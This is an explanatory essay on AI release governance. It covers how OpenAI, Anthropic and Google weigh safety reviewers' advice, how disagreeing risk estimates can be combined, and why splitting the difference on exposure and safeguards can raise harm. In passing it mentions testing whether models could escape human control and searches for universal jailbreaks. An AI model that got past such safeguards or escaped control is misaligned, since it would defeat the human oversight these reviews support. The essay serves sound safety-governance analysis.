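# When safety reviewers disagree: does splitting the difference make decisions about AI worse?

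## Who reviews AI releases for safety, and what counts as splitting the difference?

Before a company publicly releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of the day), it tests the model for dangerous abilities. Testers check, for instance, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or escape human control. Someone must then judge whether the company may release the model, and with what safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and identity checks.

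Safety reviewers often disagree. A company splits the difference when it settles the disagreement by choosing something between their positions, or a mixture of them, instead of deciding which is right. For example, if one group asks for a six-month delay and another asks for none, the company might wait three months. Whether such middle policies lead to worse decisions depends partly on who disagrees and how much power each party has.

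### Who advises and who decides

A reviewer, broadly defined, is any person or body whose judgment of safety feeds into a release decision. The most numerous reviewers are red teams, people who attack or probe a model before release to find harmful behaviour. Some are employees, such as a Google team that completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). Others are outsiders, including the more than 100 people from 29 countries who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o model before its launch in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Red teamers supply evidence but don't make the release decision, which each of the three leading companies assigns slightly differently.

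OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for the gravest risks. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and the plan for safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or "alternative deployment conditions". The group cannot block a decision or, in the company's word, "filibuster" it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and may do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so can settle a disagreement among members before it reaches the executives. The board of directors can review leadership's decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, and may reverse them or order a different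 course. The board has had that power since the first version of the rules in December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that directors could hold back a model even if management had deemed it safe.

OpenAI was still using these rules in the autumn of 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, applied them to Astra, the first model the company had rated "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* had reported the company's announcement that it was rewriting the rules because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

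It is less clear who now does the assessing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. The fullest account of the dispute is The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), to which the outlet added the company's denial on 18 August. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate fields, such as biology and cybersecurity, each own part of the work, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. The Next Web inferred that no single team now sees the whole picture, but granted that risk assessors who sit beside the engineers may get more done than a central office whose warnings are filed and ignored. The reported change did not affect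 the Safety Advisory Group's formal powers.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what may follow from it. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions. The published procedure for Risk Reports doesn't include a tie-breaker for when the two disagree. Normally they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, only after they have decided. But both bodies must approve the report first if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

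Anthropic also provides for outside reviewers who publish their disagreements. It has committed to commissioning such a review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and when it has cut so much from the public version that an outsider could no longer judge the conclusions. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers have no vote, and they receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so their criticism may well arrive after the decision.

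Google comes closest to having a deployment board, a committee that itself approves a release, sets conditions on it or blocks it. Google says the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of the parent company Alphabet, advises on long-term questions. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promises to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. It does not name that function there, but presumably means the Launch Review forum.

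Outside testers now work more closely with AI companies but have not gained a formal veto. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from private evaluators such as Apollo Research. OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on its premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover how disputes are handled. It had also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group.

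Governments are in a similar position, at least in law. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the top risk level, it committed to having government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model (OpenAI, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). But in early September 2026 the American review was voluntary and explicitly gave the government no power to preclear models, and Europe had no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A voluntary review can still affect a launch. In June, OpenAI staggered the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, for government vetting (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*).

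At OpenAI and Anthropic, most reviewers advise and one or two executives decide. An executive who picks a middle policy does so after hearing from people who cannot stop the release and whose advice can be ignored. The usual picture of a compromise, in which two parties of roughly equal strength bargain until they agree, therefore fits these companies badly.

### Three forms of compromise

The simplest compromise is a point between two positions on one scale, such as a release date or a number of users. If the launch team wants to release on 1 March and the red team on 1 September, the company might release on 1 June. A company can also compromise on exposure, or how widely it makes a model available, which combines the number of users, the range of functions and the length of time. Google DeepMind treats a deployment's scope as one factor in its risk, reasoning that a small private release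 may be much less dangerous than a large public one. It also allows a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without the full capability assessment, provided the governance function accepts the risk. Reducing exposure is therefore an official way to get a model approved, as well as a way to placate an objector.

In a package compromise, each side gets some of several disputed conditions. For example, the red team gets its identity checks and the launch team keeps its release date. There is no midpoint, only a number of possible combinations, and the conditions in them may depend on one another. Identity checks do little good if nobody is responsible for acting on what they turn up. Someone who judges each condition separately can easily miss this dependence.

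The company may also choose a third option that neither side proposed. For example, if one side wants to release the model now and the other wants to hold it back, the company might retrain it to remove the dangerous skill. The Safety Advisory Group's power to suggest alternative conditions formally allows it to propose such options. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives it a reason to look for alternatives to refusing release. A third option can be better than both original proposals, but it can also be the least examined, because the reviewers tested and argued over the other two.

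In practice, these forms of compromise overlap. A staggered release is a point on a scale if measured by the number of users, and a package if the first users must also pass checks that later users will not. The right description matters mainly because it determines what the result should be compared with.

The companies' own rules limit all three. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough. If a model needs a given set of safeguards to meet that standard, adopting half of them may leave the risk too high, and the company then should not release the model on the ground that it met the reviewers halfway. But deciding what meets the standard takes judgment (Google DeepMind concedes that its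 assessments will often be partly subjective), so reviewers who disagree about the safeguards will probably also disagree about whether the model meets it.

### Three complaints about the result

People who dislike a middle policy tend to say that "nobody wanted this". They may mean any of three things, and the differences matter.

They may mean that no reviewer ranked it first. This is true of most compromises and is not an objection by itself. In the release-date example, suppose each side gives its own preferred date a score of 100, the other side's date 0, and 1 June 80. Tossing a coin between March and September would give each side an average of 50, while June gives both sides 80. When first choices differ, any decision will disappoint somebody, and a policy that everyone ranks a close second may be the best available. The complaint has force only if something else is wrong, for instance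 if June is too late to compete in the market and too early to finish the tests.

Or they may mean that every reviewer would reject the policy as a whole, which is a more serious criticism. In the example of identity checks with nobody to act on them, the launch team dislikes the checks because they drive away customers, the red team dislikes them because they stop no attacker, and both would rather postpone the launch than go ahead on these terms. But whether reviewers reject a policy depends on the alternative. A red team that would reject a June release when it could have September may gladly accept June when the alternative is March. The criticism holds only if all the reviewers reject the policy in favour of the same alternative, or at least of alternatives that were really open to them.

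The last possible meaning is that the policy is riskier than both proposals. This is a claim about the world and has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. It says that the expected harm of the middle policy exceeds the expected harm of each original. To work out expected harm, one lists the ways in which things could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

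*H* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

The comparison is meaningful only if reviewers measure all three policies the same way, and those who disagree often don't. Suppose one plan carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion and another a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50 million. The expected losses are $1 million and $500,000. A reviewer who counts expected losses will call the first plan twice as risky, while a reviewer who counts the chance of any incident will call the second ten times as risky. Both calculations are correct, but the reviewers may then disagree about whether a middle plan is riskier than both, even though they agree on the facts.

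The choice of baseline causes similar trouble. One reviewer may count all the harm that people could do with the model, while another may count only the harm they could not already do with a rival's model that is on sale. Anthropic's rule about marginal risk exists because the second way of counting can make a dangerous release look harmless. Reviewers may also differ on whether to count what happens during a delay, such as attacks that the model would have helped defenders prevent.

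Reviewers have parts of a shared measure of risk. OpenAI classes a harm as severe if it is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It estimates both the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and is still developing a method for manipulation of the public. Reviewers who agree on a scale can still disagree about probabilities, so they may differ in good faith over whether the middle policy is the worst of the three. In that case, one can say at most that it is riskier than both proposals on one reviewer's figures. If it is the worst on everyone's figures, the claim that splitting the difference made the decision worse is about as well supported as it can be before the outcome is known.

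A policy that no reviewer finds acceptable is also no reviewer's first choice, but it is not necessarily riskier than both proposals. Reviewers may all accept a policy that is riskier than both proposals because they have all misjudged it, or all reject the safest policy under consideration because it costs too much.

### Compromise and override

Some decisions that look like bad compromises are actually overrides or agreements. In an override, one side gets its way. For example, the red team asks for a six-month delay, and the executives listen but ship the model on the original date. Delaying by two days would still be an override, even if the company called it a compromise, because the concession is only a token one. If the red team instead drops its objection because new test results have resolved its concern, the decision is an agreement.

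The distinction matters for assigning blame. If a company overrode its reviewers and harm followed, the harm is evidence about the effects of ignoring reviewers, not of compromising with them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what each side asked for before the decision, but outsiders usually see only the decision. The rules help a little, since OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and Anthropic's external reviewers may publish their objections in full, except for confidential details. If no such record becomes public, outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay was half of what the reviewers wanted, all of it, or time the engineers needed anyway.

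## Should reviewers average their estimates of the risk?

Reviewers need probabilities to compare the expected harm of two policies, and they often disagree about those probabilities. If one red team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and another thinks the chance is 30%, the company could split the difference and assume 20%. That would average the teams' beliefs rather than their policies, and reviewers who settle on 20% must still decide what to do. Similarly, two doctors may agree that a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases but still have to choose a treatment, because half a dose of each drug may cure neither.

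Whether 20% is a sensible belief depends largely on why the teams disagree. If they measured the same thing and made different mistakes, averaging will tend to cancel the mistakes out. If each team found something the other missed, the average may be far from what their combined evidence supports.

### How averaging cancels errors

Suppose a filter lets through 10% of harmful requests. One reviewer estimates 6% and another 18%. Their average, 12%, is off by 2 percentage points, while their individual estimates are off by 4 and 8. The average is more accurate than either estimate because the truth lies between them. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*.

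When two estimates bracket the truth, their average isn't always better than both. If the estimates were 9% and 17%, the average would be 13%, which is closer to the truth than the second reviewer's figure but further from it than the first's. The average is better than both only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

A weaker advantage holds in every case: the squared error of the average never exceeds the reviewers' own squared errors, averaged. (Squaring makes a large mistake count for more than several small ones.) Call the true value *t*, the reviewers' estimates *x*ᵢ and the mean of those estimates *m*. Each reviewer's error is then (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). If one squares this and averages over the reviewers, the cross terms cancel, because the deviations above and below a mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

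(*m* − *t*)² = mean of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − mean of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. So the squared error of the mean equals the mean squared error minus the variance. In the first filter example, the reviewers' squared errors are 16 and 64, which average 40. Both estimates are 6 points from the mean, so the variance is 36. Subtracting 36 from 40 leaves 4, the square of the mean's 2-point error. Since variance can't be negative, averaging can't do worse than picking a reviewer at random, and for a given level of individual accuracy, it helps more when reviewers disagree more.

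Averaging helps very little if the reviewers all err in the same direction. If a filter's true failure rate is 10% and two reviewers estimate it at 2% and 4%, their mean squared error is 50. The variance of their estimates is only 1, so averaging reduces the squared error only to 49. Red teams that try the same attacks may well underestimate the risk together, since they will all miss any weakness those attacks don't expose.

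A reviewer picked at random isn't always the right comparison, either. Jack Soll of Duke University and two colleagues studied professional economists' forecasts, in work the Fuqua School of Business describes in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*. When they ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than the average of everyone's. Safety reviewers seldom have a comparable record, because the disasters they try to predict are rare. A company could still score their predictions about things it can check soon after a release, such as how often users get past a filter.

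### Why people undervalue averaging

Many people don't see the advantage of averaging. Larrick and Soll suspected that people believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. If accuracy is measured by the size of the error, that is true only when the judges never bracket the truth, with one estimate too high and the other too low. The researchers tested people's beliefs in three experiments, using summary data, specific pairs of estimates and conceptual questions, and the mistake was common in all three. People made it less often when the judges bracketed the truth more often, and when the researchers made the bracketing easier to see. In a fourth experiment, Larrick and Soll traced the mistake to faulty rules of inference and difficulty reasoning through the possible cases. They add that people may have few opportunities to learn that they are wrong.

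Some people rely on their own judgment even when a group's would probably be more accurate. In the first of five experiments in *They don't Know Better than I do* (Yonah and Kessler, 2021), participants could earn $2 by telling which way a field of dots was moving. They could watch the dots or see the answers of 20 other observers. A single observer was right about 67% of the time, and the researchers calculated that a majority of 20 would be right about 91% of the time, but 70 of the 106 participants chose to watch the dots. Those 70 were more confident than the other participants but had been no more accurate in practice.

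People also find agreement more comforting than disagreement. In ongoing research by Soll and two colleagues, participants imagined owning a company and rated how much they would rely on four consultants. Those who saw only the consultants' expertise preferred a varied group, but those who saw only the predictions trusted consultants more when their answers were similar. An executive who hires varied red teams could easily make the same mistake and trust them less when their reports disagree.

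More disagreement isn't always better, though. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports experiments in which people estimated the same quantity twice. When they made the second estimate from the perspective of someone they disagree with, the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 36% and 42% of the time in two experiments, compared with 21% and 18% when they kept to their own perspective. Yet in the first experiment, averaging the more varied estimates had no overall benefit. This can happen because, by the identity, extra variance doesn't help if the individual errors grow by as much. Asking a reviewer to play devil's advocate may therefore widen the range of estimates without improving their average.

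### When reviewers have different evidence

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 5% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Two red teams investigate by different methods, and each finds evidence that raises its estimate from 5% to 20%. The average of their estimates is also 20%, even though an executive who hears from both teams has two reasons for worry instead of one.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and 20% to odds of 1 to 4. Each team's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 19/4, or 4.75. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the executive should multiply by both:

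1/19 × 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 1.19

Odds of 1.19 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 54%, far above either team's estimate. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. In an example borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen, one doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96%. If the first doctor averaged the two figures, hearing that a colleague agrees would make her slightly less confident. She would be more than 99.8% confident if she multiplied the odds instead, because it is very unlikely that both doctors made so serious a mistake.

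The guarantee about squared error still holds for the two red teams, but it is of little use here. Both teams gave the same figure, so the variance is zero and the average is exactly as accurate as either team. Suppose the capability is scored as 1 if the model has it and 0 if it doesn't, and 54% is the right probability on all the evidence. An estimate of 20% then has an expected squared error of about 0.37, compared with about 0.25 for an estimate of 54%.

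The calculation depends heavily on the starting point. If the teams had begun at 50% and each had come down to 20%, their combined evidence would have lowered the probability to about 6%. An executive who sees only the two final figures therefore can't tell whether they support 6% or 54%. Red teams could help by also reporting where they started and how far their findings moved them.

The teams' results are independent if, once we know whether the model has the capability, learning one team's result wouldn't help us predict the other's. The results can still be related before we know that, because both teams are more likely to find signs of the capability if the model has it. If both teams ran the same test, their results aren't independent. If that test was their only evidence, the executive should count it once and stay at 20%. If the shared test doubled the odds and each team's own work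 multiplied them by a further 2.375, the total factor is 2 × 2.375 × 2.375, or about 11.3, and the probability rises to about 37%.

Conversation can create the same problem. Easwaran and colleagues consider three people who start out 80%, 60% and 60% confident of something, where 50% counts as neutral. The first person should reach 90% after learning the other two opinions. But if the other two talk first, each moves to 69%. If the first person then treats their figures as independent, he or she reaches 95%, because each of their opinions has been counted twice. One remedy is to give dependent opinions less weight. If five reviewers provide only as much evidence as three independent ones would, each counts for three-fifths. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether there is a simple formula for the general case. A company can avoid some of the difficulty by collecting its reviewers' estimates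 before they discuss them.

Multiplying can overshoot in another way. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and both think heads is 60% likely. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is too high even if the coin is biased. They should combine their opinions about which coin it is before working out the chance of heads, which comes to a little over 60%. Red teams should similarly combine their evidence about whether a model can help with an attack before they estimate how likely an attack is.

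With these precautions, multiplying odds may be useful even to executives who can't assess the technical evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) that laypeople can sometimes use the method to resolve disagreements between experts. They build on an earlier result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

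### When reviewers read the same evidence differently

Often the teams have seen the same transcripts and test scores and still disagree. Philosophers have debated what someone should believe after disagreeing with an "epistemic peer", roughly someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, which holds that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Otherwise, he argues, they could attribute most of a series of disagreements to the other person's mistakes and come to think themselves the better judge without any outside check.

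Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 each and the other $45, and their past records are equally good. Christensen thinks that each should then consider the two answers about equally likely. This is different from agreeing on $44, which neither calculation supports.

His general rule is that one should not use the disputed reasoning to decide who has probably made the mistake. One may use other evidence, such as the fact that parents tend to overrate their own children's talents. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, one could reasonably stick to $43, because a common-sense check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. By the same rule, a red team shouldn't dismiss the launch team's estimate merely because it conflicts with the red team's own reading of the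 transcripts, but it may discount the estimate if the launch team skipped an important test or has a stake in an early release.

In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the transcripts support a 2% risk, but two careless reviewers estimate 30% and 40%. Under the equal weight view, splitting the difference at 35% would make their belief reasonable, even though both original estimates were unreasonable. If only one reviewer was careless, the careful one would still have to move halfway toward the careless estimate. Kelly argues instead for the Total Evidence View, in which the right response depends on all the relevant evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

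Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that the equal weight view threatens to undermine itself, because many able philosophers reject it. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, conciliatory views have received largely negative attention since the early debate. Weatherson's problem matters less to a company, which can adopt a procedure without believing that it is the only rational one. Kelly's problem is more serious, though an executive who can't tell which reviewer was careless has some reason to treat them equally. But unlike the friends in the restaurant, who have only their answers to go on, an executive can ask both reviewers to show their work. Averaging makes the most sense after that has failed to settle the disagreement.

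Easwaran and colleagues argue that giving two people equal weight requires only that the result stay the same if they swap opinions. Averaging their probabilities is one way to do this, and multiplying their odds is another. The researchers think philosophers have overlooked the difference because so many of their examples are symmetrical. For instance, if one person is 70% confident and the other 30%, both methods give 50%.

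The methods give different results when peers agree, even if they share all their evidence. Suppose two forecasters study the same data, which support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that the right figure is 60%, so each puts the chance of rain at 55%. When they learn that they agree, each should become 90% sure that the right figure is 60%, which raises the chance of rain to 58%. The increase is small because the second forecaster has checked how to read the data but added no new facts about the weather.

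### Estimates near a threshold

The choice of method matters most when a company has a fixed limit. Suppose it requires extra safeguards whenever the probability of a dangerous capability is 25% or more. In the example where two red teams each estimate 20%, a company that averages would release the model without the safeguards, while one that applies Bayes' rule would require them. The company can find out which method is appropriate by asking how much evidence the teams share.

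Smaller choices can also reverse the decision. If the limit is 10% and two reviewers estimate 19% and 2%, a simple average gives 10.5%, just over the limit. If the company gives the more optimistic reviewer 55% of the weight, the result is 9.65%, just under it. The order of meetings can matter too. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone who starts at 30% and splits the difference with each person in turn. If the first person says 50% and the second 80%, the final figure is 60%. In the reverse order it is 52.5%, so with a limit of 55% the two orders would lead to opposite decisions.

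Reviewers must also decide what to average. Suppose a harmful request has to get past two filters, and both reviewers think the filters fail independently. One reviewer thinks each filter misses 10% of such requests, so 1% get past both. The other thinks each misses half, so 25% get past both. The average of 1% and 25% is 13%. But if the reviewers first average their figures for a single filter, they get 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%. If they allow a release only when at most 10% of harmful requests would get past both filters, they would block this one using the first calculation and allow it using the second. If the reviewers disagree about how good this type of filter is, 13% is the better figure, because whatever makes one filter worse than expected will probably make the other worse too.

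## When is a middle policy riskier than both proposals, and when is it safer?

Reviewers who have settled what to believe, or at least whose figures to use, still have to choose a policy. If their proposals differ only in a single quantity, and more of it always means more risk, the middle policy can't be riskier than both. Suppose one reviewer would release a model to 200,000 people and another to a million, and every group of 100,000 users has a 20% chance of including someone who will cause a disaster with it. The chance of a disaster is then 36% for the small release, 74% for a middle release to 600,000 people, and 89% for the large one.

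This compromise is closer in risk to the riskier proposal than to the safer one, because a single malicious user can cause the harm and most of the risk is already present with the first few hundred thousand users. A cautious reviewer could fairly complain that the concession added little safety, but the compromise is still safer than the riskier proposal.

Moving from one proposal toward the other sometimes has two opposing effects. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can keep it secret, so that few attackers know about it, or publish the details along with a repair, so that users can protect themselves. Publishing half the details may be worse than either, since attackers learn where to look and users still have nothing to install.

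### Two choices whose effects multiply

Release decisions usually involve at least two quantities, exposure and safeguards, and the effect of one depends on the other. A simple way to write this is

harm = exposure × (1 − safeguards)

Here exposure is the share of potential users who get the model, and the safeguards figure is the share of harmful uses that the safeguards stop. A harm of 1 is the harm that would occur if every potential user had the model and nothing stopped its misuse.

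Suppose group A wants to release the model to everyone, with filters that stop 90% of harmful uses. Group B thinks such filters would ruin the model for research and wants to give it to a tenth of users, almost unfiltered. The company chooses the midpoint on both access and filtering.

| Policy | Exposure | Safeguards | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Proposal B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
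| Halfway on both | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| A's exposure, B's safeguards | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| B's exposure, A's safeguards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Both groups are cautious, but A relies on filters and B on keeping the number of users small. The compromise weakens both precautions, and the harm is nearly three times what either proposal would have caused. Checking the two numbers separately would not reveal the problem, because each lies between the groups' proposed figures.

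To see where the extra harm comes from, call the exposures *x*ᴀ and *x*ʙ and the safeguards *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ. The harm of the halfway policy is

¼ (*x*ᴀ + *x*ʙ) × [(1 − *s*ᴀ) + (1 − *s*ʙ)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. Two are the harms of the original proposals, and the other two are the harms of the mixed packages in the last rows of the table. The halfway policy therefore has the average harm of all four, (0.10 + 0.09 + 0.90 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.275, and most of that comes from a package nobody proposed, in which everyone gets a nearly unfiltered model. Subtracting the average harm of the two original proposals leaves the penalty for meeting halfway:

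penalty = (*x*ᴀ − *x*ʙ)(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ) / 4

The middle policy's harm exceeds the average harm of the two proposals by the gap in exposure times the gap in safeguards, divided by four. In the example, the difference is 0.9 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.18, so the middle policy's harm is 0.275, compared with an average of 0.095 for the two proposals.

The halfway policy is riskier than both proposals whenever the penalty is larger than half the difference between their harms. When the proposals are about equally safe, as here, even a small penalty makes the halfway policy riskier than both. That is also when an executive has the least reason to prefer one proposal and may be most tempted to split the difference. Even if group A moves only a tenth of the way towards B, harm rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because exposure falls only to 0.91 while safeguards fall to 0.82.

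The midpoint's harm equals the average of the two proposals' harms if the groups agree on either quantity, and falls below that average if one group is more cautious about both. Suppose a launch team wants full exposure and safeguards of 0.1, for a harm of 0.90, while a red team wants exposure of 0.1 and safeguards of 0.9, for a harm of 0.01. Meeting halfway again gives 0.55 and 0.5, with a harm of 0.275. The red team still has good reason to object, because that is more than 27 times the harm of its own proposal. But it is 0.18 below the average of the two proposals, and the compromise isn't riskier than both. The problem therefore doesn't arise in the ordinary dispute, where one side simply wants more caution than the other, but only when each side is more cautious about a different quantity.

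Groups A and B could also compromise without meeting halfway on each number. Tossing a coin between their proposals would give an expected harm of 0.095. Or the company could give 90% of users the filtered model and 10% the nearly unfiltered one, for a harm of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it vets the 10% so that they are only a tenth as likely as other users to misuse the model, the harm falls to 0.099.

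Anthropic sells its most capable models in roughly this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. The company thus chooses exposure and safeguards together for each group of users.

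### Where the formula fits badly

The formula describes bulk misuse, such as sending fraudulent messages, fairly well. Twice as many users will send about twice as many messages, and a filter that catches half of them prevents about half the harm. The formula fits less well when a single success is enough for a catastrophe, because harm stops growing once success is nearly certain.

It also fits badly if safeguards get weaker as more people attack them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) without finding one. A thousand members of the public could spend as many hours in a single evening. If full exposure weakened group A's filters from 0.9 to 0.6 while smaller releases left them intact, A's proposal would have a harm of 0.40, and the halfway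 policy's harm would fall between those of the two proposals after all.

With open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, the two quantities can hardly be chosen separately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) draws on earlier work that attributes both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that users can customise them and developers can barely monitor them. A user who can customise a model can often remove its safeguards, so a proposal to publish the weights "with half of the safeguards" may amount to publishing them with almost none.

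Finally, the formula accounts for the number of users, but not for who they are or for the benefits of a release. Either omission can matter more than the calculated result.

### Measures that need each other

In the table, raising safeguards from 0.1 to 0.9 prevents 0.80 of harm if everyone has the model but only 0.08 if a tenth of users do. Economists would call wide exposure and strong safeguards complements. The management magazine strategy+business defines complementary changes as those worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. The penalty for meeting halfway is exactly a quarter of the 0.72 difference between the two harm figures. The penalty for adopting half of each measure grows as the two measures depend more on each other.

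In *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1995) applied the idea to how firms organise production. For example, a factory gains little from buying machines it can quickly adapt to new products if it keeps making one product in long runs. The old and new systems may both work well, but a combination of half of each may work worse than either.

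Economists have a more general warning about partial reform, called the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1956. (*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) discusses its origins.) *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and at least two of them fail, fixing one may not improve the outcome, and violating another might even help.

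A filter that blocks all questions about software flaws may prevent many break-ins if attackers have no other source of help. But if they already have an equally capable model without a filter, it stops only the defenders, who wanted to find and repair the flaws. So a reviewer who has shown that a complete set of safeguards would work hasn't shown that half of the set is better than none.

How often a partial step backfires is disputed. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected that conclusion and maintained that the effect of any one change depends on its context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is more dismissive, describing the whole theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". For safety reviewers, the theory's modest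 claim that a partial step can backfire seems hard to deny, so someone has to check whether the proposed step does. Often it won't. In the exposure formula, for example, adding safeguards always reduces harm at a given level of exposure.

Half measures are especially wasteful when a safeguard does nothing below some minimum. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) gives the example of voting, where a few more votes change nothing if too few other people vote the same way. Similarly, if investigators need a month of records to recognise an attack, keeping records for two weeks may halve the cost but catch no attackers. Suppose safeguards below 0.6 in the earlier example are useless. The harm from group A's proposal is still 0.10, and the harm from group B's rises from 0.09 to 0.10. The halfway policy, with safeguards at 0.5, now has a harm of 0.55.

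Anthropic applied a minimum of this kind in April 2026, when it gave its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It did not offer the public a version with partly built safeguards. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

Another of Parfit's examples allows both a good compromise and a bad one. Two rescuers who can't easily communicate must each follow one of three plans. If both follow plan B or both follow plan C, they save ten people. If both follow plan A, they save nine. If their plans don't match, they save nobody. Suppose one adviser favours B and another favours C. An organiser who splits the difference by assigning B to one rescuer and C to the other will save nobody, while assigning both rescuers plan A, which neither adviser prefers, would save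 nine.

### When the safest option is certain not to be the best

Parfit also discusses a case about trapped miners, which he credits to Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). In the version from *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), ten miners are together in one of two shafts, but the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, and all ten drown if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and drowns only one miner.

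| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected deaths at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blocking neither shaft is certainly not the best action, because anyone who knew where the miners were could save all ten. But the rescuers should clearly still do it, since it reduces expected deaths from five to one. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this is the right choice under most reasonable moral theories, including those that don't judge actions only by their consequences.

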